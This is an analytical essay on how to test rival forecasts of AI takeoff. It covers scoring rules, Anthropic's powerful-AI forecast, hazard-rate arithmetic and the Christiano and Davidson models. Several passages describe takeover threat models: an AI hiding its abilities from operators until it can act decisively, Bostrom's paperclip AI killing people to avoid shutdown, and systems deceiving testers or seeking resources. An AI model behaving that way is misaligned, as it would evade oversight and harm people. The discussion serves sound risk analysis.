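# Testing rival forecasts of AI takeoff: timing, the shape of risk, and scoring claims that resolve late

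## What a takeoff forecast claims and what makes it testable

AI forecasting means assigning dates and probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a forecast means little without its author's definition. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated capability arrives. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or to transforming the economy. Takeoff speed is the time between two milestones that the forecaster has to state.

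Suppose two forecasters, A and B, share a definition of AGI and give it even odds of arriving by 2032. A expects the twenty years after AGI to resemble a sped-up industrial revolution, while B expects systems far beyond any human within months. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, explains why this difference matters. In a gradual takeoff (by Christiano's test, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year), people can see the change coming, test weaker systems and involve governments, and no single actor controls the result. In an abrupt takeoff, there is little warning, researchers have to finish the safety work before they can test it, and whoever builds the first such system may decide the outcome. If AGI does arrive in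 2032, A and B will both have been right about timing, but its arrival won't show which of them is right about what follows.

### Conditions for a test

To learn anything sooner, A and B need an earlier event on which they disagree. They might ask whether output per hour worked in the United States will grow by more than 4% in any calendar year up to 2030. That question has an observable and a date, but they also need to agree in advance on a resolution rule, such as using the first annual figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for each year and ignoring later revisions. Each of them then writes down a probability before anyone knows the answer, and the two probabilities have to differ.

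A expects AI to spread through the economy as it becomes more capable, and assigns a probability of 60%. B assigns 20%, and could argue, as Yudkowsky does, that growth figures might stay flat until very late because regulators can hold products back and a deceptive AI could hide what it can do.

If growth passes 4%, the result favours A by 0.60 / 0.20, or 3 to 1. This likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If growth stays below 4%, the result favours B by 2 to 1, because B gave that outcome 80% and A gave it 40%. An onlooker multiplies their prior odds by the ratio. If they started undecided, they would end at 75% for A in the first case and 33% in the second. If both forecasters had said 60%, the ratio would be 1 either way, and the onlooker would learn nothing from the outcome about who is right.

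One question seldom gives strong evidence for either view, but the ratios from several questions can be multiplied if the questions are independent under each view. If A's probabilities are correct, it takes about eight questions as good as this one before the onlooker can expect odds of 20 to 1. When the rival forecasts are as close as 70% and 60%, it takes about 140. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, where they point out that a forecast is a probability but the outcome is only a yes or a no. Testing takeoff forecasts would probably take more questions than these figures suggest, because one year of fast progress would push many of the answers the same way, so the questions would not be independent.

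### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule grades each forecaster separately, without the comparison that a likelihood ratio requires. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A's 60% gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the growth comes and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer zero are better. A gets ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the growth comes and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it does not. B's 20% gets ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the growth comes, which is 1.10 below A's score. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which here is ln 3.

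Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Let someone believe the probability is *q* and report *p*. Their expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Their expected logarithmic score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). It rises as *p* climbs towards *q* and falls beyond it, so honesty again does best. Plenty of natural-looking rules lack this property. Under the plain distance between probability and outcome, someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for claiming certainty.

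The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. This matters for catastrophes, where much of the disagreement is between small probabilities. As an example of ordinary Brier scores, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149 when Bosse and colleagues had AI models forecast 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. About 29% of the questions came out "yes", so answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

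### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

Forecasts are seldom published in testable form. In March 2025 recommendations to the White House science office, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system in a 2024 essay. The system would use every interface available to a person working remotely, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vivid phrase that is hard to test.

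In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, tried to make this testable by specifying what powerful AI would be able to automate. He listed virtually all of AI research and development (R&D), at a pace at least comparable to progress with human labour; the remote part of scientific R&D at any given company in most relevant fields; and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He allowed that computing power might be too scarce to do all of this at once. He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year and charitably extended it to the first half. The forecast clearly fails if AIs obviously cannot do any of these things at the start of July 2027.

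He treated automated AI R&D as the minimum, since staff at AI companies could judge it fairly easily. But the rule does not settle whether the forecast came true if an AI could run AI research by July 2027 but could not do most office work.

Anthropic also gave no probability. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but the company's formal submission to the White House said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and put his own figure at about 6%. On those numbers, powerful AI arriving on schedule would favour Anthropic's view by about 8 to 1, whereas a missed deadline would favour Greenblatt's by a little under 2 to 1. If Anthropic meant only 25%, a miss would favour Greenblatt's view by just 1.25 to 1. A miss is therefore much weaker evidence than a hit, and Greenblatt warned against changing one's mind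 much because of a miss alone.

This is why he wanted earlier signs. Anthropic had offered few, so he built some on its behalf. He started with AI 2027, a published scenario of very fast progress, and judged the world to be about four months behind it. He then compressed the scenario's remaining 27 months into 17 so that powerful AI would appear in March 2027.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Ability on engineering work inside an AI company |
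|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point: succeeds about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Succeeds at most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Succeeds at most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Succeeds at most tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | No single figure | Automates research engineering fully, or virtually so |
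| February 2027 | No single figure | Automates AI R&D fully, or virtually so |

A speed-up of 5 here means AI help is worth as much to the company as having every research engineer work five times as fast. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. He wrote in advance that if the June 2026 row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from about 6% to perhaps 15%. If progress landed between the two paths, he would shorten his timelines and thought Anthropic should lengthen its own. He conceded that outsiders would struggle to verify a speed-up inside a private company.

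Part of his own forecast then proved wrong. In the spring of 2026 he wrote, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that AIs could often complete software projects that take people months or longer, as long as the results are easy and inexpensive to check. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. He had expected the 50% horizon on such projects to be about 4 times the horizon on the standard tasks of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, but it looked more like 20 times. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, which is what his table describes, the horizon was still only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. He therefore nearly doubled his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%, but did not restate the 6%.

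In early December 2026 the July deadline is still seven months away. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that AI is not yet capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that achieving this loop is the core of the company's business plan. To keep to the compressed timeline, recursive self-improvement would have to go from a plan in late October to working by February. This evidence leans towards Greenblatt but is not decisive, because the timeline puts its steepest acceleration in the last few months.

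A rival forecast of nearly the same observable gives a much later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI R&D, using deliberately conservative assumptions and with computing power and algorithms improving at current rates.

Greenblatt's rule is about what AIs can do, and it does not cover work they are never allowed to try. In November, Amodei wrote that it would not be safe to let Claude build its successors alone, as reported in Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). If Anthropic never lets Claude try, the people judging the forecast in July 2027 will have to decide whether Claude could have done it.

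### How tests break

Loose wording does the most to make a forecast hard to test. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code. Redwood Research dates that window to between June and September 2025. Greenblatt thought the prediction had failed, though he granted that the matter was complicated. Tahiti Infos reports that Anthropic's prospectus puts Claude's share of contributions to the company's own code at over 90% in September 2026. A defender can cite that figure, and a critic can reply that it covers one company a year after the window closed. Even a clear verdict would not have taught anyone much about takeoff. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic employees estimated their speed-up at only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

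Other questions fail because nobody can resolve them, and a forecasting platform then has to annul them. Bosse and colleagues built an automated system that took 14,073 questions that were clear in intent but too imprecisely worded to resolve, rewrote them with explicit criteria, and kept 1,499 after filtering. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of these by hand and found that 3 needed annulling. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform where people write the questions. With only three annulled questions, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the lower rate could be luck. Their questions also had to remain resolvable for only about three months, while A's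 and B's productivity question depends on a government statistic continuing in the same form until 2031.

The remaining risk is that the forecast changes before it can be tested. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability, hold for "a year or two longer". Counted from June, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028, a window that opens about when the original one closes. In September he argued for slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports. Someone could later blame a missed date on such a slowdown, and neither Anthropic's forecast nor Greenblatt's rule covers that case. So far that would be a poor excuse, because an outside group found in November that Anthropic was developing its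 systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

The meanings of labels also shift. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that many chief executives now suggest AGI is already here. In The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, the Anthropic researcher Tao Lin gives a personal forecast of "broadly superhuman AI" around the end of 2027, meaning systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field. Anyone who can choose between those standards afterwards can score the same forecast as a hit or a miss.

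Changing the milestone does no harm if the forecaster says so. In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt switched to "parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave a 30% chance of reaching parity, a lower bar than full automation, by the end of 2028. A footnote puts full automation at about 26%, which is the figure to compare with his earlier 15%.

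## Why the timing of AI and the shape of its risk are separate claims

Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, and neither forecast gives the chance that it will do serious harm. People often express that chance as p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. This single number combines four quantities that a forecaster could state separately. Each row of this table shows two people who disagree about only one of them.

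| Quantity | One person's view | The other person's view |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date of AGI | 2030 | 2045 |
| Time from arrival to wide impact | 1 year | 30 years |
| Probability of serious harm, given arrival | 5% | 40% |
| Spread of that harm over time and severity | Mostly extinction, within a few years | Mostly disasters that people recover from, over a century |

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, thinks much of the real disagreement comes from differing views on how long AI will take to change the world once it arrives. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she observes that even people who worry little about extinction often expect AGI within ten years now. She suspects they also expect AI to take very long to change the physical world. To compare such views, she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries,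 materials and robotics. On a fast-takeoff view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, then quickly produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. A six-month lead in AI could then amount to centuries of weapons research and decide a war. On a slow-takeoff view, AI's self-improvement also depends on automating physical production, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. She thinks many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly or not at all.

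AI could pose serious risks even if it changes the economy slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity. The journalist Derek Thompson responded to them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor report that Thompson accepts their case for slow effects on jobs but is far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They grant that the two questions need separate arguments. A company has to reorganise its work before AI makes it more productive, but an attacker can use a new capability at once. The risk from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from that capability.

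### What quiet years can show

Forecasters can describe how risk is spread over time with a hazard rate, *h*(*t*), the chance per year that the harm happens given that it has not happened yet. The probability of harm by time *T* is

P(harm by *T*) = 1 − exp(−∫*h*(*t*) d*t*),

with the integral running from now to *T*. If the hazard is constant, the integral is just *hT*.

Two new forecasters, A and B, each put the total risk of catastrophe at 30%. A spreads it evenly over the next 25 years, and B over the next 1,000, a timescale on which some sceptics of near-term danger see substantial risk. With a constant annual hazard *h* over *T* years, a total risk of 30% requires *hT* = −ln 0.7 = 0.357. A's hazard is therefore 0.357/25, or about 1.4% a year, and B's is about 0.036% a year. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is exp(−0.057) = 94.5% under A and exp(−0.0014) = 99.9% under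 B. The likelihood ratio is 1.06 in B's favour, which would raise an undecided onlooker's credence in B from 50% to about 51%.

Waiting longer does little to distinguish A from B. Even if all 25 years pass quietly, the likelihood ratio in favor of B is only 1.4, because that outcome had a probability of 70% under A and 99% under B.

These figures assume that the hazard is constant over time. Someone who fears a sudden AI takeover may expect almost no hazard until AI passes some threshold and a great deal soon afterwards. That person thinks the years before the threshold are slightly more likely to be calm than B does, so calm in those years would very slightly favour the more alarmed forecaster.

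Extinction poses a further difficulty because it would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Suppose one person gives extinction this century a 25% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Extinction would favour the higher figure by 250 to 1. Survival, the only result anyone could observe, favours the lower figure by about 1.3 to 1. If forecasters receive scores only when humanity survives, even the logarithmic rule stops being proper, because they do best by reporting zero whatever they believe. Forecasts of smaller disasters avoid this problem, which is a good reason to state how severe the expected harm is.

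### Sudden, accumulating and ordinary harm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, which she defines as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The first is decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by an AI far more capable than people, leads to such a catastrophe.

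The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument for decisive risk. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and almost any goal gives it reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In his thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might stop it and because their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh describes the mechanism as a single source of disruption that reaches nearly every system society relies on. Each resource the AI gains makes the next one easier to get and makes outside intervention harder.

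If this view is right, economic figures may give little warning, as Yudkowsky argues. Cotra expects physical technology to improve little during a fast, software-driven takeoff, whereas in a slow one physical changes would appear before AI could fully automate science. The earlier signs would appear inside AI companies, in systems that deceive their testers, seek resources nobody gave them or take over AI research.

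Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would ever get enough power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if it broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Critics can reply that a deceptive AI would behave well until it was powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve its detection too. But a clean test record does little to show whether a system is deceptive, because a safe system and a sufficiently skilled deceiver would both produce one.

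Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which people could have survived any one of the problems by itself. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrustful governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

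Here the signs would be failures that spread from one sector to another and slower recovery from comparable shocks. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data on them, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which makes her hypothesis hard to test. If society recovers from ten shocks, it could be resilient, or it could have not yet reached the threshold. The final collapse might also look just like a decisive event. If a cyberattack triggered it, for example, investigators could only tell the two apart by judging whether society could have survived the same attack ten years earlier.

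Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious but more familiar harms, such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and a decline in social trust. They say their emphasis roughly matches accumulative risk, except that Kasirzadeh relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about people and companies using AI for ordinary gain. They also differ in thinking the result is unlikely to be existential. They leave out military AI, which is a large omission for anyone estimating total risk.

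Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow because developers must first turn a new AI method into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must adapt to them. Electric power had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factories had to redesign their layouts first. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to measure how intensively people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

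Rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would count against the view in *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, though it concedes that these predictions need more precise wording. By contrast, the newsletter of the same name said that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the view, because the argument assumes that capabilities may keep advancing rapidly.

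### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which they agree. Several concern policy: alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) is unsolved, AI should not control critical systems, companies should be more open, and a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous.

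The two camps agree about much of the next few years, which makes their forecasts harder to test. Both expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They think AI could outscore experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Both camps also think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 camp only barely agrees. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

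A high benchmark score or a botched booking therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Both camps expected AI to be unable to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Greenblatt's finding about months-long software projects may count against that expectation, but because both camps held it, the finding does not show which has the better account of what comes next.

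The camps disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to produce systems that can overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think better technical design cannot remove those limits, because AI will still need real-world data and experience. They accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, but don't say how much more likely. A better test would track what happens after that point. If physical technology still advanced at its old pace for several years after AI research was fully automated, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

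Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen regard alignment as essential to safety after strong AGI because they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment.

### Risk under different conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all, but they doubt it will happen. Any overall risk figure they gave would mostly reflect that doubt rather than how dangerous they think such a world would be.

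A conditional forecast states the two parts separately. Considering only takeoff speed,

P(harm) = P(fast) × P(harm | fast) + P(slow) × P(harm | slow),

where the vertical bar means "given". Three invented forecasters show what the total conceals.

| Forecaster | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 5% | 41% |
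| E | 20% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

C and D give different overall risk figures only because they disagree about the speed of takeoff. C and E give the same overall figure for different reasons. If takeoff is slow, C and D will both lower their risk estimates to 5%, while E will stay at 14%.

Arrival date also matters because an early arrival leaves less time for safety work. A fuller forecast would give a risk for each combination of early or late arrival with fast or slow takeoff. It should also account for how timing and speed are related, since Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably expect AGI later. Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival 50% and fast takeoff 50%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%, but a forecaster who thinks they tend to occur together might say 40%. If nearly all the danger comes from an early arrival with a fast takeoff,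 assuming independence understates the risk by more than a third.

Only one of these combinations will happen, so most of the conditional forecasts will never be scored. They also do not show what a deliberate delay would achieve. A forecaster might associate late arrival with safety because a serious accident would slow development and improve precautions. Slowing development without the accident might have a different effect.

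### One probability or two bounds

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all numerical estimates of AI risk. They argue that a well-grounded probability needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker, and that AI risk has neither. They also distinguish uncertainty about how events will unfold from uncertainty about whether a danger exists at all. The asteroid YR4 is an example of the second kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intent, in the second category, because research might show that the true risk is zero.

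This distinction affects how much a forecaster can learn from different kinds of evidence. Someone might reach A's 30% by putting a 40% chance on the danger being real and, if it is real, a 75% risk over 25 years. Four quiet years would lower the 40% only to about 35%, while research that settled whether the danger is real would move it to 0 or 100%.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a different way to express such ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, since two are definitely blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Estimating from the visible sides alone gives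 a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% between certainty that catastrophe will occur (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance. Belief is then *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and he calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). He applies this to a study in which sceptics put the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics were 49.95% certain that there will be no catastrophe and the concerned group were only 0.15% certain. They would then differ about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much is unknown.

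Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and says the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs do differ. The result also depends heavily on his formula, which leaves ignorance out of the probability. If the experts split their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same numbers would give about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, far from the probabilities they reported.

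Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard method puts both at 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

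The main reply to Lohn is that decisions still need probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. In a simple cost-benefit comparison, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss exceeds 1%. In Lohn's example, the concerned group's Belief is 0.05% and its Plausibility is 99.85%, so the bounds don't settle whether to buy it. A government that goes by Plausibility will buy the safeguard and one that goes by Belief will not, so in practice each has treated the probability as above or below 1%. Bounds this wide are also nearly useless for testing forecasts, since neither a catastrophe nor a century without one would count against them.

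Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers could show rival forecasters where to look for a test. If the forecasters disagree mainly about the evidence against catastrophe, another argument about how an AI might seize power is unlikely to narrow their disagreement.

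## What rival takeoff models predict before takeoff begins

A takeoff forecast can be tested in advance only if it implies something about the years before takeoff. In the best-known test, proposed in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), a slow takeoff has a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in normal times. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before the first two-year doubling (41% a year), a prediction that could be checked sooner.

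Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be quick. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, compares the test with Bostrom's definitions. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Bostrom would therefore call many of Christiano's slow takeoffs moderate.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online discussion, gives an example in which AI can replace people in any job, world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output. With a little ordinary growth added, the economy more than doubles in those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.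 Yet growth from AI alone is only 2% in the first of those years, then 7%, 20% and 50%, and 100% in the year after.

If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. By then the economy has grown by only about 50% in four years, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this simple economy, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output tripling every year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the leading AI companies' revenue growth at about 4.1 times a year. That is above the dividing line, but the rate would have to hold while revenue rose from about $20 billion to many trillions.

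### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubts that growth figures will give any warning. He expects economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He accepts that weaker systems will come before the decisive one, but doubts that they will have a proportionate effect. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, because they would notice the rest. A small gain in ability could therefore cause a very large change in behaviour. As an example of the effect of regulation, he says people can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour saves little while approval takes months.

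Christiano replied that people can measure AI's ability to improve AI without human help, and that he expected this ability to rise gradually. He argued that when AI takes over the research from people, it should at first make progress about as fast as they did, because a much faster AI would have taken over earlier. He expected efficiency to double about every year with human researchers and about every six months once AI did most of the work, with later doublings getting faster still. He also allowed that a fast takeoff could start while AI companies made up only 1% of the economy. His reply is about AI research rather than world output, and the later models are also about AI research.

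The output test is also lopsided. A four-year doubling would count heavily against Yudkowsky as soon as it was complete, while a catastrophe during ordinary growth would support him but leave nobody able to score it. Both men expect ordinary growth until one of these happens. They eventually bet on a mathematics competition instead.

Measured output may also understate what AI does. Suppose AI makes the goods that account for half the cost of a fixed basket ten times cheaper, and other prices stay the same. The basket then costs 55% of its old price, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes those goods 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same money buys slightly less than twice as much. The much larger advance in technology adds little to measured output because the goods that AI cannot make cheaper account for most of the basket's remaining cost.

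Christiano later put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%, by his own test of whether output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. He gave 10–20% to something like the world Yudkowsky describes. Kokotajlo gave fast takeoff about 85% by the output test and 70% in the intuitive sense. A fast takeoff by the output test would therefore favour Kokotajlo over Christiano by 2.8 to 1. It is harder to say how much a slow takeoff would favour Christiano, because Christiano's other 70% includes futures with no takeoff at all and futures in which a single power halts growth before it gets that far.

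Christiano also had to withdraw a historical claim after AI Impacts found jumps of this shape between 10,000 and 4,000 BC in a dataset of world output. He had meant to set a threshold that no plausible precedent could meet. He accepted the correction but distrusted the figures, which rely on estimates of ancient populations and assume nearly constant output per person.

In 2026, people still disagreed about whether anything they had seen bore on the question. One side pointed out that neither doubling had happened and AI had no visible effect on world output. They concluded that takeoff had not begun, so nobody could have observed its speed. The other side replied that AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics, so takeoff had begun, though AI's abilities were more uneven than the old models assumed. Their opponents answered that Christiano had expected very powerful AI to arrive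 in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, so if takeoff had begun in a world this ordinary, he would call it fast. That is a good argument against anyone who thinks takeoff has started, but it does not settle the test for those who think takeoff is decades away.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, replaces the growth test with milestones closer to the technology. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of it. AI may reach these milestones years before companies put that ability to use.

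The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. More effective compute lets AI automate a larger fraction of tasks. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, so AI helps improve software and chips, which raises effective compute again. Impressive results also attract investors, who pay for larger training runs. Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs. He expected the step from 20% to 100% of tasks to take about three years, and AI far beyond human ability to follow within another year.

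A worked example shows why he expects the last stage to be so quick. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doubling is 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, it will take 4 million researcher-years. A company with enough computing power to train AGI could then run perhaps 100 million copies of it. Divided equally among them, the work would take about two weeks, and the example allows a month.

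The answer depends most on the gap in effective compute between the two milestones. Davidson's estimates run from a factor of 10 to a factor of a billion, with the most weight near 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and AI doesn't help with research, a factor of 10 takes one year to cross, 10,000 takes four years, and a billion takes nine. Researchers could start to measure the gap by giving successive models the same economically weighted sample of tasks and plotting the share they can do against effective compute. The curve would be only a rough guide, because the last tasks may be much harder than the first.

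Bottlenecks matter too. A hundred million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. Davidson represents this with a standard economic formula, in which a parameter ρ controls how well one input can replace another. In a simplified version with research labour *L* and computing power *K* in equal shares, research output is

(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Davidson used ρ = −0.5, which means that with fixed computing power, even unlimited labour raises output only fourfold. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32-fold, and at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. A modest error in ρ could therefore change the forecast from a brief speed-up to an explosion, or the reverse.

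With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His inputs were too low, but this is little evidence about the three-year gap, which nobody can start measuring until AI passes 20%.

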